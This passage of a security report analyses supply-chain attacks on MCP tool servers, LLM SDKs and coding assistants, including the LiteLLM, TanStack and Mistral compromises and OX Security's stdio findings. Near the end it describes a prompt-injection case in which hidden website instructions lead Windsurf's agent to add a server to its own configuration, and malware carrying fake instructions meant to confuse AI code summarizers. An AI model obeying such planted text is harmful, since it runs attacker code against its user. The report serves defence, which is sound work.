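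The download contained two malicious programs. The first, Beretta, collects data from about 200 browsers, wallets and other applications, including the password manager KeePass. Apiiro could not find an earlier report that identified Beretta as a separate program. Threat feeds and an earlier report had labeled it StealC, but Apiiro found that it uses different encryption and a different configuration format. The second program monitors the clipboard, and when the user copies a cryptocurrency address, it replaces the address with one of 23 belonging to the attackers. It is stored in a file called `msedgeview.dll`, in a folder that appears to belong to Microsoft's Edge browser. Edge keeps no file of that name there, so finding one is a sign of infection.

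The 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, not counting transfers between the attackers' own wallets, which Apiiro excluded. The Hacker News points out that this total measures money received, not victims' losses, and that Apiiro published no count of victims. The total also excludes anything the attackers took using stolen passwords and wallet keys. Because the whole campaign used the same addresses, the amount that came through the two MCP servers can't be determined, and it may have been very little.

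GitHub had removed 17 repositories by the day of Apiiro's report, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later, according to ThreatRoundup. The campaign published nothing on npm or PyPI, so those registries' malware scans could not catch it.

### Why approving tool calls stops neither kind of harm

Unlike postmark-mcp, the MIOU servers ran their malicious code as soon as they started, and that code could take anything the user's account could reach. It was unrelated to the servers' advertised purpose and worked even if the advertised tools didn't. Starting a server once was enough, so a user who became suspicious and deleted it a minute later would have been too late.

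postmark-mcp did harm to data in transit. It copied only the emails that users sent through it and left the rest of the computer alone. The tool had to keep working, because a broken one would soon have been uninstalled, and the attacker's haul grew with every message. A sandbox that kept the server away from the user's files would have limited the MIOU attack but made no difference here, since an email server has to receive emails and has to contact the email service. A remote server can do this kind of harm just as easily as a local one.

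Many host applications ask the user to approve each tool call, but this does not prevent harm at launch, because a local server is already running before the model can call any of its tools. For example, a user who refused every tool call to the Lighter server would still have had their passwords stolen.

With postmark-mcp, the approval prompt appeared before the email was sent, but it could show only the recipient, subject and text the model had requested. It showed these accurately. The server's own code then added a hidden recipient, where neither the host nor the model could see it. Even if a user had read every prompt carefully and approved each one for good reason, the attacker would still have received every email.

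The user gave the decisive approval when adding the server. Even a host that displayed the full command then would have shown the name `postmark-mcp`, which a user looking for Postmark's server would have expected.

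## Dependencies downloaded each time a server starts

Pinning a tool server's version does not pin the packages it depends on, so the server may run different code next week even if a user has checked its publisher, code and version.

### How a launcher chooses packages

Suppose a user pins an imaginary Python server to version 1.4.0 with this command:

```
uvx example-server@1.4.0
```

According to Astral's documentation and the uvx source code on docs.rs, the launcher goes through roughly these steps:

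1. It turns the command into a requirement that the package named `example-server` must be exactly version 1.4.0. The requirement mentions no other package.
2. It checks whether the user has already installed the server permanently with a separate command, `uv tool install`. If that installation meets the requirement, uvx uses it.
3. Otherwise, it resolves the dependencies. It reads which packages version 1.4.0 needs and which versions of each the author allows. It normally picks the newest version that fits, then reads what that package needs in turn, and continues until nothing is missing.
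4. It looks in its cache for a suitable environment, which is a self-contained folder of installed packages. If there is none, it builds one and downloads whatever it lacks.
5. It starts the server from that environment.

The pin fixes the result of the first step but not the third. If `example-server` requires litellm 1.0 or later, every future release of litellm qualifies, including one that an attacker publishes. Most starts reuse a cached environment, so a malicious release reaches the user only when uvx next builds a new one.

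Python developers have a good reason to leave version ranges open, because libraries in the same program have to share one copy of each dependency. If one library requires version 2.1 of a dependency and another requires 2.2, no installer can satisfy both. *Pre-PEP*, a proposal on Python's discussion forum, explains that convention therefore discourages authors from setting upper limits. An author may well have tested the server against a lock file, but that file normally stays in the source repository, and the published package contains only the ranges.

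The proposal would have let authors put the lock file inside the package. Ordinary installers would have ignored the file unless the user asked for it, but launchers could have behaved differently. A developer who had helped design Python's package format objected that most packages have to work alongside others, that PyPI could host lock files separately, and that even an optional standard is nearly impossible to withdraw. The first objection matters little for tool servers because a launcher gives each one its own environment. The proposer stopped pursuing a standard and expected to build an internal tool instead.

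Unplanned updates are often just a nuisance. In August 2025, a newer MCP SDK broke a server that connects assistants to Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs. According to a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), uvx had been updating dependencies automatically. One user suggested a temporary fix, a file that makes uvx use the older SDK. The server's developer then changed the SDK requirement from version 1.12.3 or later to exactly 1.12.3.

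### Corelight's tests

James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, tested how much a pinned MCP server changes in practice (Zorz, 2026, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*). He ran the tests on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The configuration named one fixed release of the server, and nobody edited it. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP SDK.

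One community server in the lab came with a lock file that included hashes, but the launcher did not use it and installed from the package's declared version ranges. Each time the launcher rebuilt the environment, it chose the versions of about 60 packages again.

An assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most of these starts reused an existing environment, but the cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days. Although Zorz mentions no malware in the updates, malicious code in any dependency would have had the same access as the tool servers on this workstation. In a single week, those servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

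Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogs and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installed the server or built a container image. An image keeps the same packages until someone rebuilds it, so the 23 servers were not equally exposed. The sample was small and not random, so the two-thirds share may not hold for tool servers in general. Lagermann told Zorz that every administrator he had talked to used at least one server with this problem, but did not say how many he had talked to.

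Corelight then pinned five servers to specific commits and installed each one once from a lock file with hashes. It turned off update checks and had the assistants start the installed programs directly, without a launcher. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and the list of installed packages never changed. This is expected when nothing in the setup looks for new versions, but the test does rule out a forgotten update mechanism.

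A frozen package keeps its known vulnerabilities until somebody updates it. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them were security-sensitive. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. Someone who uses a launcher to avoid this kind of work may not keep up with these checks and updates.

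### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers stole a publishing token from the LiteLLM project, then published two malicious versions of its model library, litellm, on 24 March 2026. The library was a dependency of FutureSearch's old tool server.

LiteLLM used Trivy, an open-source program that looks for security flaws, in its build pipeline. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), a group called TeamPCP, which attacked several projects that month, had compromised Trivy five days earlier. The group had redirected version tags in one of Trivy's GitHub repositories to malicious code. LiteLLM's pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning a version, as many users did with litellm, and the malicious code stole the token that the pipeline used to publish on PyPI.

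LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the maintainers believe the attack came through Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the exposed token to Trivy.

The attackers used the token to upload version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. They didn't change the source code on GitHub, and neither version had a matching release there, but an installer fetching the newest version from PyPI doesn't check for one.

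In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, the attackers hid the malware in `proxy_server.py`, part of the gateway that passes requests from many programs to many models. The malware ran only when a program loaded the gateway code, so it did not affect developers who used the library just to call a model.

Version 1.82.8 also contained a startup file, `litellm_init.pth`. Files ending in `.pth` normally tell Python where to look for additional packages, but they can also contain code that Python executes every time it starts. The malware ran whenever any Python program started in that environment, even if the program didn't use litellm. When a launcher installed and started a tool server, the malware ran straight after installation.

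Hash checks would not have stopped version 1.82.8, because the attackers had published the startup file as a regular part of the package and its hash was correct. Snyk points out that pip's strict hash-checking mode would have accepted it. A lock file from the day before would have kept 1.82.8 out because it named an older version.

The malware searched for SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud and database credentials, files of project secrets, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, a day-old address unrelated to LiteLLM. It then tried to install a backdoor, disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", that would check every five minutes for another program to run.

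If the malware found the right credentials for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, it copied all the secrets stored there and tried to install the backdoor on every machine. Snyk notes that a LiteLLM gateway is a more valuable target than a typical application because it may hold keys for several model providers.

### How a tool server gave the attack away

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, had Cursor open that morning, with the company's old tool server in its configuration. At 10:58, Cursor reconnected to the server and uvx fetched the server's dependencies, including litellm 1.82.8, which had been on PyPI for six minutes. Another project on the same laptop was safe because it required a litellm version below 1.77.3. That limit did not apply to the tool server, which had its own environment and a looser requirement.

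McMahon noticed the attack because of a bug in the malware. The startup file launched a second Python process to do the stealing. That process also read the startup file when it started, so it launched a third, and so on, until about 11,000 processes had brought the laptop to a near standstill. The malware created the file for its backdoor at 11:07, but the file was still empty when McMahon forced the laptop to shut down at 11:09. FutureSearch acknowledges that without the bug, the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

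FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the conversation in which McMahon investigated the crash with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude first said the strange processes were not malware and attributed them to the way it ran Python commands. McMahon was not convinced and asked it to keep looking. At 11:40, Claude found the startup file in uv's cache. At 11:58, it downloaded a fresh copy of litellm from PyPI into an isolated container and found the same file.

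McMahon emailed PyPI's security team and LiteLLM's maintainers. FutureSearch published its public warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), at 12:02. During later edits to the warning, McMahon reopened Cursor, and opening the editor was enough to trigger the malicious package again.

At about 12:44, the attackers tried to suppress discussion of the attack by posting 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in its GitHub thread within 102 seconds. They then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the thread. Users opened another one and continued the discussion on the forum Hacker News.

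After PyPI quarantined the package, LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their keys, and the malicious versions were gone from PyPI by 15:27. On 30 March, the project released version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build pins its dependencies. LiteLLM listed MCP servers among the software that could have installed a malicious version for users who had not chosen litellm themselves. Any stolen passwords or keys remained usable after the package was removed, until their owners replaced them.

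### How long it lasted and how many copies went out

Accounts of the attack disagree about how long the malicious versions were available.

| Source | Time available on PyPI | When it ended (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | About 11:20 |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 11:25 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 13:11, if counted from 10:39 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | About 13:38 |

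The two short figures can't be right, because Claude could still download the malware from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI's figure is the most reliable, since its staff carried out the quarantine. PyPI also says the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, the time FutureSearch's timeline gives for McMahon's email to PyPI. The match suggests that PyPI counted from the upload of version 1.82.7.

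The same disagreement explains most of the gap between the two download counts. Using PyPI's public download logs, FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions between 10:39 and 11:25. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole attack. If both counts are accurate, about 72,000 downloads happened in the 106 minutes that FutureSearch left out, or about 680 a minute, compared with about 1,020 a minute in the first 46. Neither source explains the slowdown, but the public warnings may have contributed.

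Both figures can include repeated downloads by build systems and copies fetched by researchers, so neither is a count of victims. FutureSearch goes too far in treating each of the 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 as an environment in which the malware ran. Claude's download at 11:58, for example, was only for inspection. Python also reads startup files only when it starts, so the malware normally did not run until the next Python process started after the installation.

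It is also unclear how many of the downloads were for tool servers. FutureSearch counted 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8, of which 8,901 were made with the uv installer, which includes uvx. But developers use uv for many things besides running tool servers.

### How many installations were open to it

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of litellm installations were unpinned. The estimate compares downloads of the malicious versions with the usual number of installations, about 1,700 a minute:

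```
119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 783 downloads a minute
783 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%
```

The calculation assumes that installations that morning would otherwise have run at their average rate, and that every download of a malicious version came from an installer selecting the newest release it could accept. The average is uncertain. PyPI's range of 15 to 20 million installations a week is about 1,490 to 1,980 a minute, which would put the unpinned share between 39% and 53%. Snyk's higher figure of 3.4 million downloads a day would lower it to 33%. "Unpinned" here also includes installations with a version range wide enough to admit the malicious release.

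FutureSearch took a different approach and looked at the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list litellm as a direct dependency. It found that 2,054 of them, or 88%, allowed the malicious versions:

| Limit on the litellm version | Packages | Open to the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum only | 1,388 | Yes |
| Maximum, but set too high | 383 | Yes |
| Maximum low enough to exclude them | 74 | No |
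| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

FutureSearch's 88% and PyPI's 40% to 50% can both be right. FutureSearch counted each package once, however many people used it, while a popular application can account for thousands of the downloads in PyPI's figure. Developers may also use a lock file to keep litellm at a safe version in their application, even though the application's other dependencies would accept a newer one.

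For tool servers started through a launcher, the 88% figure is probably the better guide. The launcher normally has no lock file, so it can install any version in the range set by the package's author. But FutureSearch did not study tool servers separately, and it left out packages that get litellm through another package, such as an AI framework.

### The chance of catching a short-lived release

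A malicious release that lasts two and a half hours may seem easy to miss. Corelight's figures allow a rough estimate of the chance that a server catches it. Assume that the launcher rebuilds the server's environment once every two days, at a random time:

```
2.5 hours ÷ 48 hours ≈ 0.052, or about 5%
0.052 × 1,000 workstations ≈ 52 workstations
```

The estimate also assumes that each workstation runs one server that depends on the compromised package, that the server's version range allows the malicious release, and that every rebuild installs that release. A company whose servers don't depend on the package isn't exposed to that attack.

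The expected number is 52 whether or not the workstations rebuild independently. If they do, the actual number will usually fall between about 38 and 66. If they all rebuild when staff arrive at nine o'clock, an attack at that hour could reach nearly every machine, and one that began and ended overnight might reach none.

The time of day also affects the average. If rebuilds happen only during an eight-hour working day, two days contain only 16 hours in which one could occur. An attack entirely within those hours would reach, on average, about 156 out of 1,000 workstations, or about 16%. The LiteLLM attack ran from late morning to early afternoon in much of Europe.

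The weakest assumption is that rebuilds are independent of new releases. Judging from the source code on docs.rs, uvx appears to resolve the dependencies before it chooses a cached environment. If so, a new release could cause a rebuild the next time the server starts, and the risk would depend more on the number of starts than on the number of past rebuilds. Corelight's busiest example started 162 times in a week, an average of 2.4 times every two and a half hours. If those starts came at random and each one picked up new releases, the chance of installing the malicious version would be about 91%.

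That is close to a worst case. uv also caches information about packages, and according to Astral, the `--refresh` option makes it check that information again, so an ordinary start may miss a very recent release. Astral also says that uvx reuses its stored copy of a tool, which suggests the same, though the documentation's example concerns the tool itself and not the packages it depends on. McMahon's server, however, picked up litellm 1.82.8 within six minutes of its release. One case isn't enough to establish how uvx usually behaves, but such a short delay would be unlikely if rebuilds came at random every two days. For a server in daily use that depends on the compromised package, 5% is probably too low.

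## Hijacked SDK releases and worms

An attacker who can publish a malicious version of one package usually gains more from a client SDK than from a tool server. An SDK that calls a paid model needs the API key, so malicious code inside the SDK can read the key without searching for it. Many applications also load their SDKs on production servers that hold database passwords and cloud credentials. People can also install an SDK without choosing to, as FutureSearch did with litellm.

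### How one compromise pays for the next

The most useful thing for malware to find on a developer's machine may be a publishing token, because it gives the attacker another package and all of that package's users. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes the cycle that follows:

1. The attacker publishes a malicious release of a genuine package.
2. A developer or a build pipeline installs it, and the malware copies whatever credentials it finds.
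3. If any of those credentials can publish packages, the attacker releases malicious versions of every package they control.
4. Other people install those packages, and the malware searches their machines in turn.

The theft of litellm's token through Trivy was one round of this cycle. A worm repeats the cycle without anyone directing it. The best-known example is Shai-Hulud. According to JFrog, which sells security tools, the worm looks for publishing access to npm, inserts itself into the packages it can reach, raises their version numbers and publishes them again. It finds those packages by using npm's public search to list everything the victim maintains.

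Most people who install a package can't publish any, so most infections end with the theft. The worm spreads through the few who can publish. One person may control dozens of packages, so an outbreak can spread from one project to more than a hundred packages in an evening.

### The attack on TanStack

TanStack maintains widely used libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, a wave that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud began with its packages. TanStack released its packages through trusted publishing, so the attackers had no stored npm token to steal and had to run their own code inside the release workflow. TanStack's Tanner Linsley explained how they did it in an account published the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces (all times are UTC).

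Anyone can propose a change to a GitHub project by opening a pull request. GitHub normally doesn't run automated workflows on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them. TanStack had a workflow that used a different trigger, `pull_request_target`, which skips this approval and runs in the main project's context. The workflow built the submitted code to measure how the change would affect package sizes, and at 11:11 it ran the attackers' program.

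**Poisoning the cache.** The workflow's author had foreseen some of the danger and given this job read-only permissions. Those permissions don't apply to the cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages for later runs to reuse. Pull requests of this kind shared a cache with the release workflow, and the attackers' program put altered files there under the name that the release workflow would look up. At 11:31, the attackers removed the changes from the pull request and closed it, so anyone who looked at it afterwards would have seen no changes.

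**Taking the identity token.** At 19:15, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache and ran the attackers' code. The code read the memory of the program that runs GitHub's workflows, found the identity token for trusted publishing, and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. A few minutes later, the code took a token and published again during a second run. Between 19:20 and 19:26, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

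None of these techniques was new. Linsley says the attackers had copied the script for reading memory from an attack in March 2025, including the comment crediting its source. Security researchers had also warned for years about the trigger. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* calls it "unsafe at any speed" and says projects should never use it. TanStack has since removed the trigger and turned off its build caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

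The malicious packages listed an extra dependency, which npm fetched from what looked like TanStack's own GitHub repository. The attackers had put the file in a fork, and GitHub can serve a commit from a fork under the original project's address. They therefore didn't need permission to change TanStack's repository, although SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) concluded from the address that they must have had it.

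An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. Linsley attributes the quick detection partly to luck, since a more careful attacker would not have broken the tests and might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Removing the packages took longer because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version if other packages depend on it. TanStack could only mark the releases as deprecated and wait for npm's staff to remove them.

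### How the wave reached Mistral's SDKs

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of the day. SafeDep's list, which also covers PyPI, has 404 versions of 172 packages. It includes Guardrails AI, a Python library that checks model output, and 65 packages from the automation company UiPath, including an SDK for agents. Three other listed packages, `@squawk/mcp`, `cmux-agent-mcp` and `nextmove-mcp`, appear from their names to be tool servers.

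The French AI company Mistral publishes official SDKs for calling its models. In its advisory, Mistral (2026) says that the worm led to malicious releases of these SDKs on both registries and that the investigation found an infected developer device. The first malicious SDK release appeared around three hours after TanStack's.

| | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious releases** | Nine versions, across three packages | One version, `mistralai` 2.4.6 |
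| **Uploaded (UTC)** | 11 May, between 22:00 and 23:00 | 12 May, between 00:00 and 01:00 |
| **Removed (UTC)** | 12 May, between 01:00 and 02:00 | 12 May, between 03:00 and 04:00 |
| **Meant to run** | On installation | When a program loads the library, on Linux only |
| **Effect** | None | Theft of credentials |

The npm releases did nothing because their install script tried to start `tanstack_runner.js`, but the file in the package had a different name. The attackers had evidently reused a template from the TanStack packages without fully updating it.

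The PyPI release worked, downloading a second program and running it in the background whenever an application on Linux loaded the SDK. SafeDep points out that a test that only installed the package would have missed this. A rule against install scripts would not have stopped it either. Most production servers run Linux, so targeting only Linux did little to limit the attack's reach.

Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers got permission to publish on PyPI. SafeDep found that the npm malware stole npm and GitHub tokens but did not look for PyPI tokens. Mistral's GitHub repository had no matching release, so the attackers probably uploaded the file directly with a credential they had obtained some other way.

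### What the victims reported

Mistral says the attack did not affect its own global infrastructure, and it closed its investigation on 14 May. The advisory does not include the number of downloads or affected customers. It instructs anyone who installed a malicious version to clean the machine and replace every secret accessible from it.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware in the TanStack packages infected two employees' devices, and that the attackers then got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could use. The attackers took a limited amount of credential material, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached user data or production systems, or altered its software.

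The repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI used to sign its apps. Operating systems check these certificates to confirm that an app is genuine. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had misused them, but decided to replace them. Because two computers had been infected, everyone with an OpenAI app on a Mac had to update it by 12 June.

OpenAI had been introducing a cooldown for new packages since an earlier attack on axios, a JavaScript library, but the two devices had not yet received the setting. OpenAI says the setting would have blocked the download. This is believable because JFrog reports that security companies had flagged all of the wave's packages within 24 hours. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service, now also waits three days by default before proposing a routine update.

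Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, received a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the intruders got no further than the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems. All three companies were reporting on themselves, though Grafana also hired the security company Mandiant for an independent audit.

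### Why the malicious packages had valid attestations

The TanStack releases carried provenance attestations that passed every cryptographic check. The attestations correctly identified GitHub's build service, TanStack's repository and TanStack's release workflow, because the attackers were running code inside that workflow and signed with its identity.

npm's built-in provenance reaches Build Level 2 of SLSA, an industry standard that grades how well a build system resists tampering. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated statement of where the package came from. Some reports said that the attestations met Level 3, but the SLSA project corrected them. Level 3 also requires isolation that stops one build from planting false entries in another's cache, reaching the platform's signing secrets or affecting the environment of a later build, all of which happened in the TanStack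 attack.

SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is right in this case, because the attack could not have reached the release workflow without the shared cache. A Level 3 system can still faithfully build malicious source code. On GitHub, reaching that level also requires building through a shared workflow, so developers have to trust whoever controls it.

An attestation is good evidence against an impostor. Whoever uploaded the fake `postmark-mcp` could not have produced one that named Postmark's repository. A missing attestation can also expose a release that bypassed the usual pipeline, if the project's other releases have attestations and somebody notices the gap. But an attestation doesn't identify who wrote the code that the pipeline ran. According to the developer blog getcommit.dev, attackers used a stolen GitHub account in June 2026 to start Red Hat's pipeline,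 which then built and signed malicious versions of 32 npm packages.

The TanStack packages came from the expected workflow, so checking for that would have made no difference. SLSA suggests watching for new packages that appear on npm during a workflow run that ends in failure, as happened in both runs here. An alert for this could have caught the attack within minutes, but only because the attackers had broken the tests.

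Linsley sees a more general weakness in trusted publishing. Nobody reviews individual releases, and once a maintainer has set up the system, any code that runs in the workflow can obtain permission to publish. npm's approval step for staged releases adds that review, provided the maintainer looks at the package before approving it.

### Keys and settings of coding assistants

Much of what these worms steal, such as cloud passwords and SSH keys, was already a target before LLMs existed. The configuration files of AI assistants are a newer target. They often store, in plain text, the keys that tool servers use to log in to services. If someone has connected an assistant to email, a database and a code repository, one file may contain the keys to all three.

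*Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes malware that looked for such keys. On 8 June, attackers published malicious versions of six Python packages for genetics and other biological research within a minute. PyPI quarantined all six within half an hour, after reports from Raj's company, Endor Labs. The packages had nothing to do with tool servers, but the malware searched for the credentials of six coding assistants, including Claude, Codex, Gemini and Copilot.

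The malware also contained two tricks aimed at defenders who use or permit AI tools. The file opened with about a hundred lines of fake instructions asking for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Raj thinks they were meant to confuse AI systems that summarize suspicious code. The malware also tried to send stolen data to Anthropic's web address, using a key that could not have worked. Many companies allow traffic to that address, so the attempts would have looked like ordinary use of Claude while the theft went through other channels.

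A project folder can include Claude Code settings that run a command whenever a session starts. The code editor VS Code can similarly run tasks when someone opens a folder. During the May wave, the malware used stolen GitHub tokens to add such settings to the victim's repositories, along with a complete copy of itself, so that it could run again when someone opened the project in either tool. SafeDep found that it looked up as many as 50 branches (parallel versions of a project's code). It skipped a few, probably the main ones, where a strange change would have been more likely to attract attention.

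After that, the malware could spread without the package that had delivered it. A developer who had uninstalled the bad release and replaced every key could be infected again by opening a colleague's branch, even if the colleague had never installed the package. The host application runs the command itself, without involving the assistant's model.

SafeDep says the malware starts when the developer opens the project, without any other explicit action. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) mentions a prompt that asks whether the user trusts the project's authors, so the developer may have one chance to refuse, though few are likely to do so for their own team's repository.

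In August, OX Security, which sells tools for securing software development, found these malicious settings for Claude Code and VS Code in a GitHub repository linked from the official MCP Registry. The link was in the listing for V.A.P.E, a tool server for cryptocurrency security. The PyPI package linked from the same listing was clean.

The registry holds no code, and a user who installed the server with a launcher would have received the clean package. OX Security therefore overstates the case when it presents this as the first Shai-Hulud malware delivered directly through the registry. The risk was to people who opened the source code in one of the two programs, perhaps to check it before installing. OX describes the repositories it found as belonging to developers with compromised accounts, so the server's author was probably another victim.

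Neither a malware scan of the package nor the MCP Registry's ownership checks could have caught this, because the package was clean and presumably belonged to the author who listed it.

### Waves from August to October 2026

Unit 42 reports that somebody released the worm's source code on 12 May and that copycats soon followed. Later attacks that use the same code may therefore come from different people.

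On 4 August, attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* calls the worm in this wave of attacks ChainDrop and says keyv was downloaded more than 600 million times in the preceding month. The malicious version must have reached far fewer machines.

Estimates of the wave's size vary widely. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports two counts by SafeDep and one by the security company Aikido. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* reports Microsoft's count, and Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* gives the highest number of versions.

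| Who counted | Packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDep, confirmed in npm's registry | 79 | 353 |
| SafeDep, including its wider monitoring | 353 | 442 |
| Microsoft | More than 400 | – |
| Aikido | At least 868 | 1,381 |
| Sonatype | – | 2,225 |

Only the first row is a confirmed count. The Hacker News gives two broader totals but notes that neither could be reproduced, because no complete public list existed. The companies also counted at different times while the worm was still spreading.

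The malicious keyv release relied on an install script, and npm v12 had been blocking install scripts by default for almost four weeks. So the worm must have spread through older versions of npm, other installers that still ran these scripts, or projects that had chosen to allow them.

Two of the autumn's attacks hit LLM tooling directly. On 23 September, Zanki (2026) reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that attackers had taken over two packages of MemOS, which gives LLM applications long-term memory. One was a plugin for the AI agent OpenClaw. The attackers reportedly got publishing tokens by exploiting the project's release pipeline, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026).

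The plugin's malware ran when the agent started or recalled something from memory, so it didn't need an install script. It received the text of the user's prompt as well as details of the machine. A user who had pasted a password into a conversation might have exposed it, even if no file on the computer contained it.

On 8 October, attackers also compromised the npm SDK of Tensorlake, an AI infrastructure company. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identified version 0.5.144 as malicious. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, reports that the worm searched for Claude's configuration files and cloud credentials, and generated valid attestations for the packages it infected.

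The malware also installed a program that kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner had revoked the token, which is the usual first response to a theft, the program deleted the user's home folder. JFrog had found a similar mechanism in the May wave. Sonatype therefore advises victims to remove the malware and anything it has left behind before they revoke credentials, but the attacker can keep using the stolen credentials until the cleanup is finished.

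## Flaws inherited from shared SDK code

A library can endanger the applications built on it even if no attacker has tampered with it. If the library contains a mistake or leaves a dangerous choice to the developers who use it, every application that calls that code may inherit the problem. Hash checks and provenance attestations don't detect these flaws, because the release is genuine.

A flaw in an SDK may reach an application through several other packages. In research that began in November 2025, OX Security tested GPT Researcher, an open-source program that let users add a tool server by entering a command. Any command they entered ran on the machine. GPT Researcher used an adapter from the AI framework LangChain, so the researchers first blamed the adapter, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. They then found that the adapter only passed the command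 to the official MCP SDK, which ran it. OX published its findings on 15 April 2026 and called this a systemic vulnerability in MCP. Anthropic did not accept that it was a vulnerability.

### How a setting becomes a command

To start a local server over the stdio transport, the SDK needs the name of a program and a list of arguments. A developer can supply them in two ways:

```
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["weather.py"])
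StdioServerParameters(command=form.command, args=form.arguments)
```

In the first line, the developer chooses the program. In the second, the values come from a settings form, so whoever can fill in the form chooses the program. The SDK receives ordinary text in both cases and has no way to determine its source.

According to the source code that Model Context Protocol publishes, the Python SDK has the operating system start the program and connects to its input and output before the two exchange any MCP messages. If the program isn't a tool server, this exchange fails and the application reports an error, but the program has already run. A command that deletes a folder can finish without sending an MCP message, and an administrator who sees the error may think nothing happened.

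flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing product, criticizes the SDK for executing first and validating second. But a client can't ask a program whether it is a tool server until the program is running. Any useful check would have to examine the command before launch, and the SDK has no such check. It does withhold most of the application's environment variables, where developers often keep API keys, unless the configuration adds them. This keeps some secrets from the new program, but not those stored in files.

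### What OX Security found

OX Security looked for products that let someone other than the machine's owner supply the command. It made more than 30 disclosures to vendors and maintainers, and ran commands on six live services with paying customers. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVEs (entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities), all rated high or critical. All twelve are for applications, not MCP SDKs.

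The simplest attacks used an open settings page. LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, gave a session token to any visitor, who could then add a "server" and run commands without logging in. LangFlow's developers designed it for local use, but OX found 915 installations on the public internet. LiteLLM's gateway and Bisheng, another AI platform, both required a login, but anyone could register for a Bisheng account.

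Letta and DocsGPT showed users a form for remote servers only, but their backends still accepted stdio connections. OX Security intercepted the request from its own browser, changed the connection type to stdio and added a command. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes this attack on Letta's production servers.

Flowise and Upsonic had tried to guard against this danger by allowing only certain programs, including npx. OX bypassed the restriction in one step by using an npx option to run a program that was not allowed.

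The attack on Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, started on a hostile website, where the user copied a harmless-looking prompt. The site served Windsurf different content with hidden instructions, which led the agent to add a new server to its own configuration file. Windsurf then launched the server without giving the user a chance to approve it. OX calls this a zero-click attack, although the user did have to visit the site and copy the prompt.

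OX also submitted a harmless test server to 11 directories, and nine accepted it without a security review, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. This problem is separate from the SDK's behavior. A user who installs a malicious server from a directory intends to start it, so checking who wrote the configuration would not reveal the problem.

### How OX arrived at 150 million and 200,000

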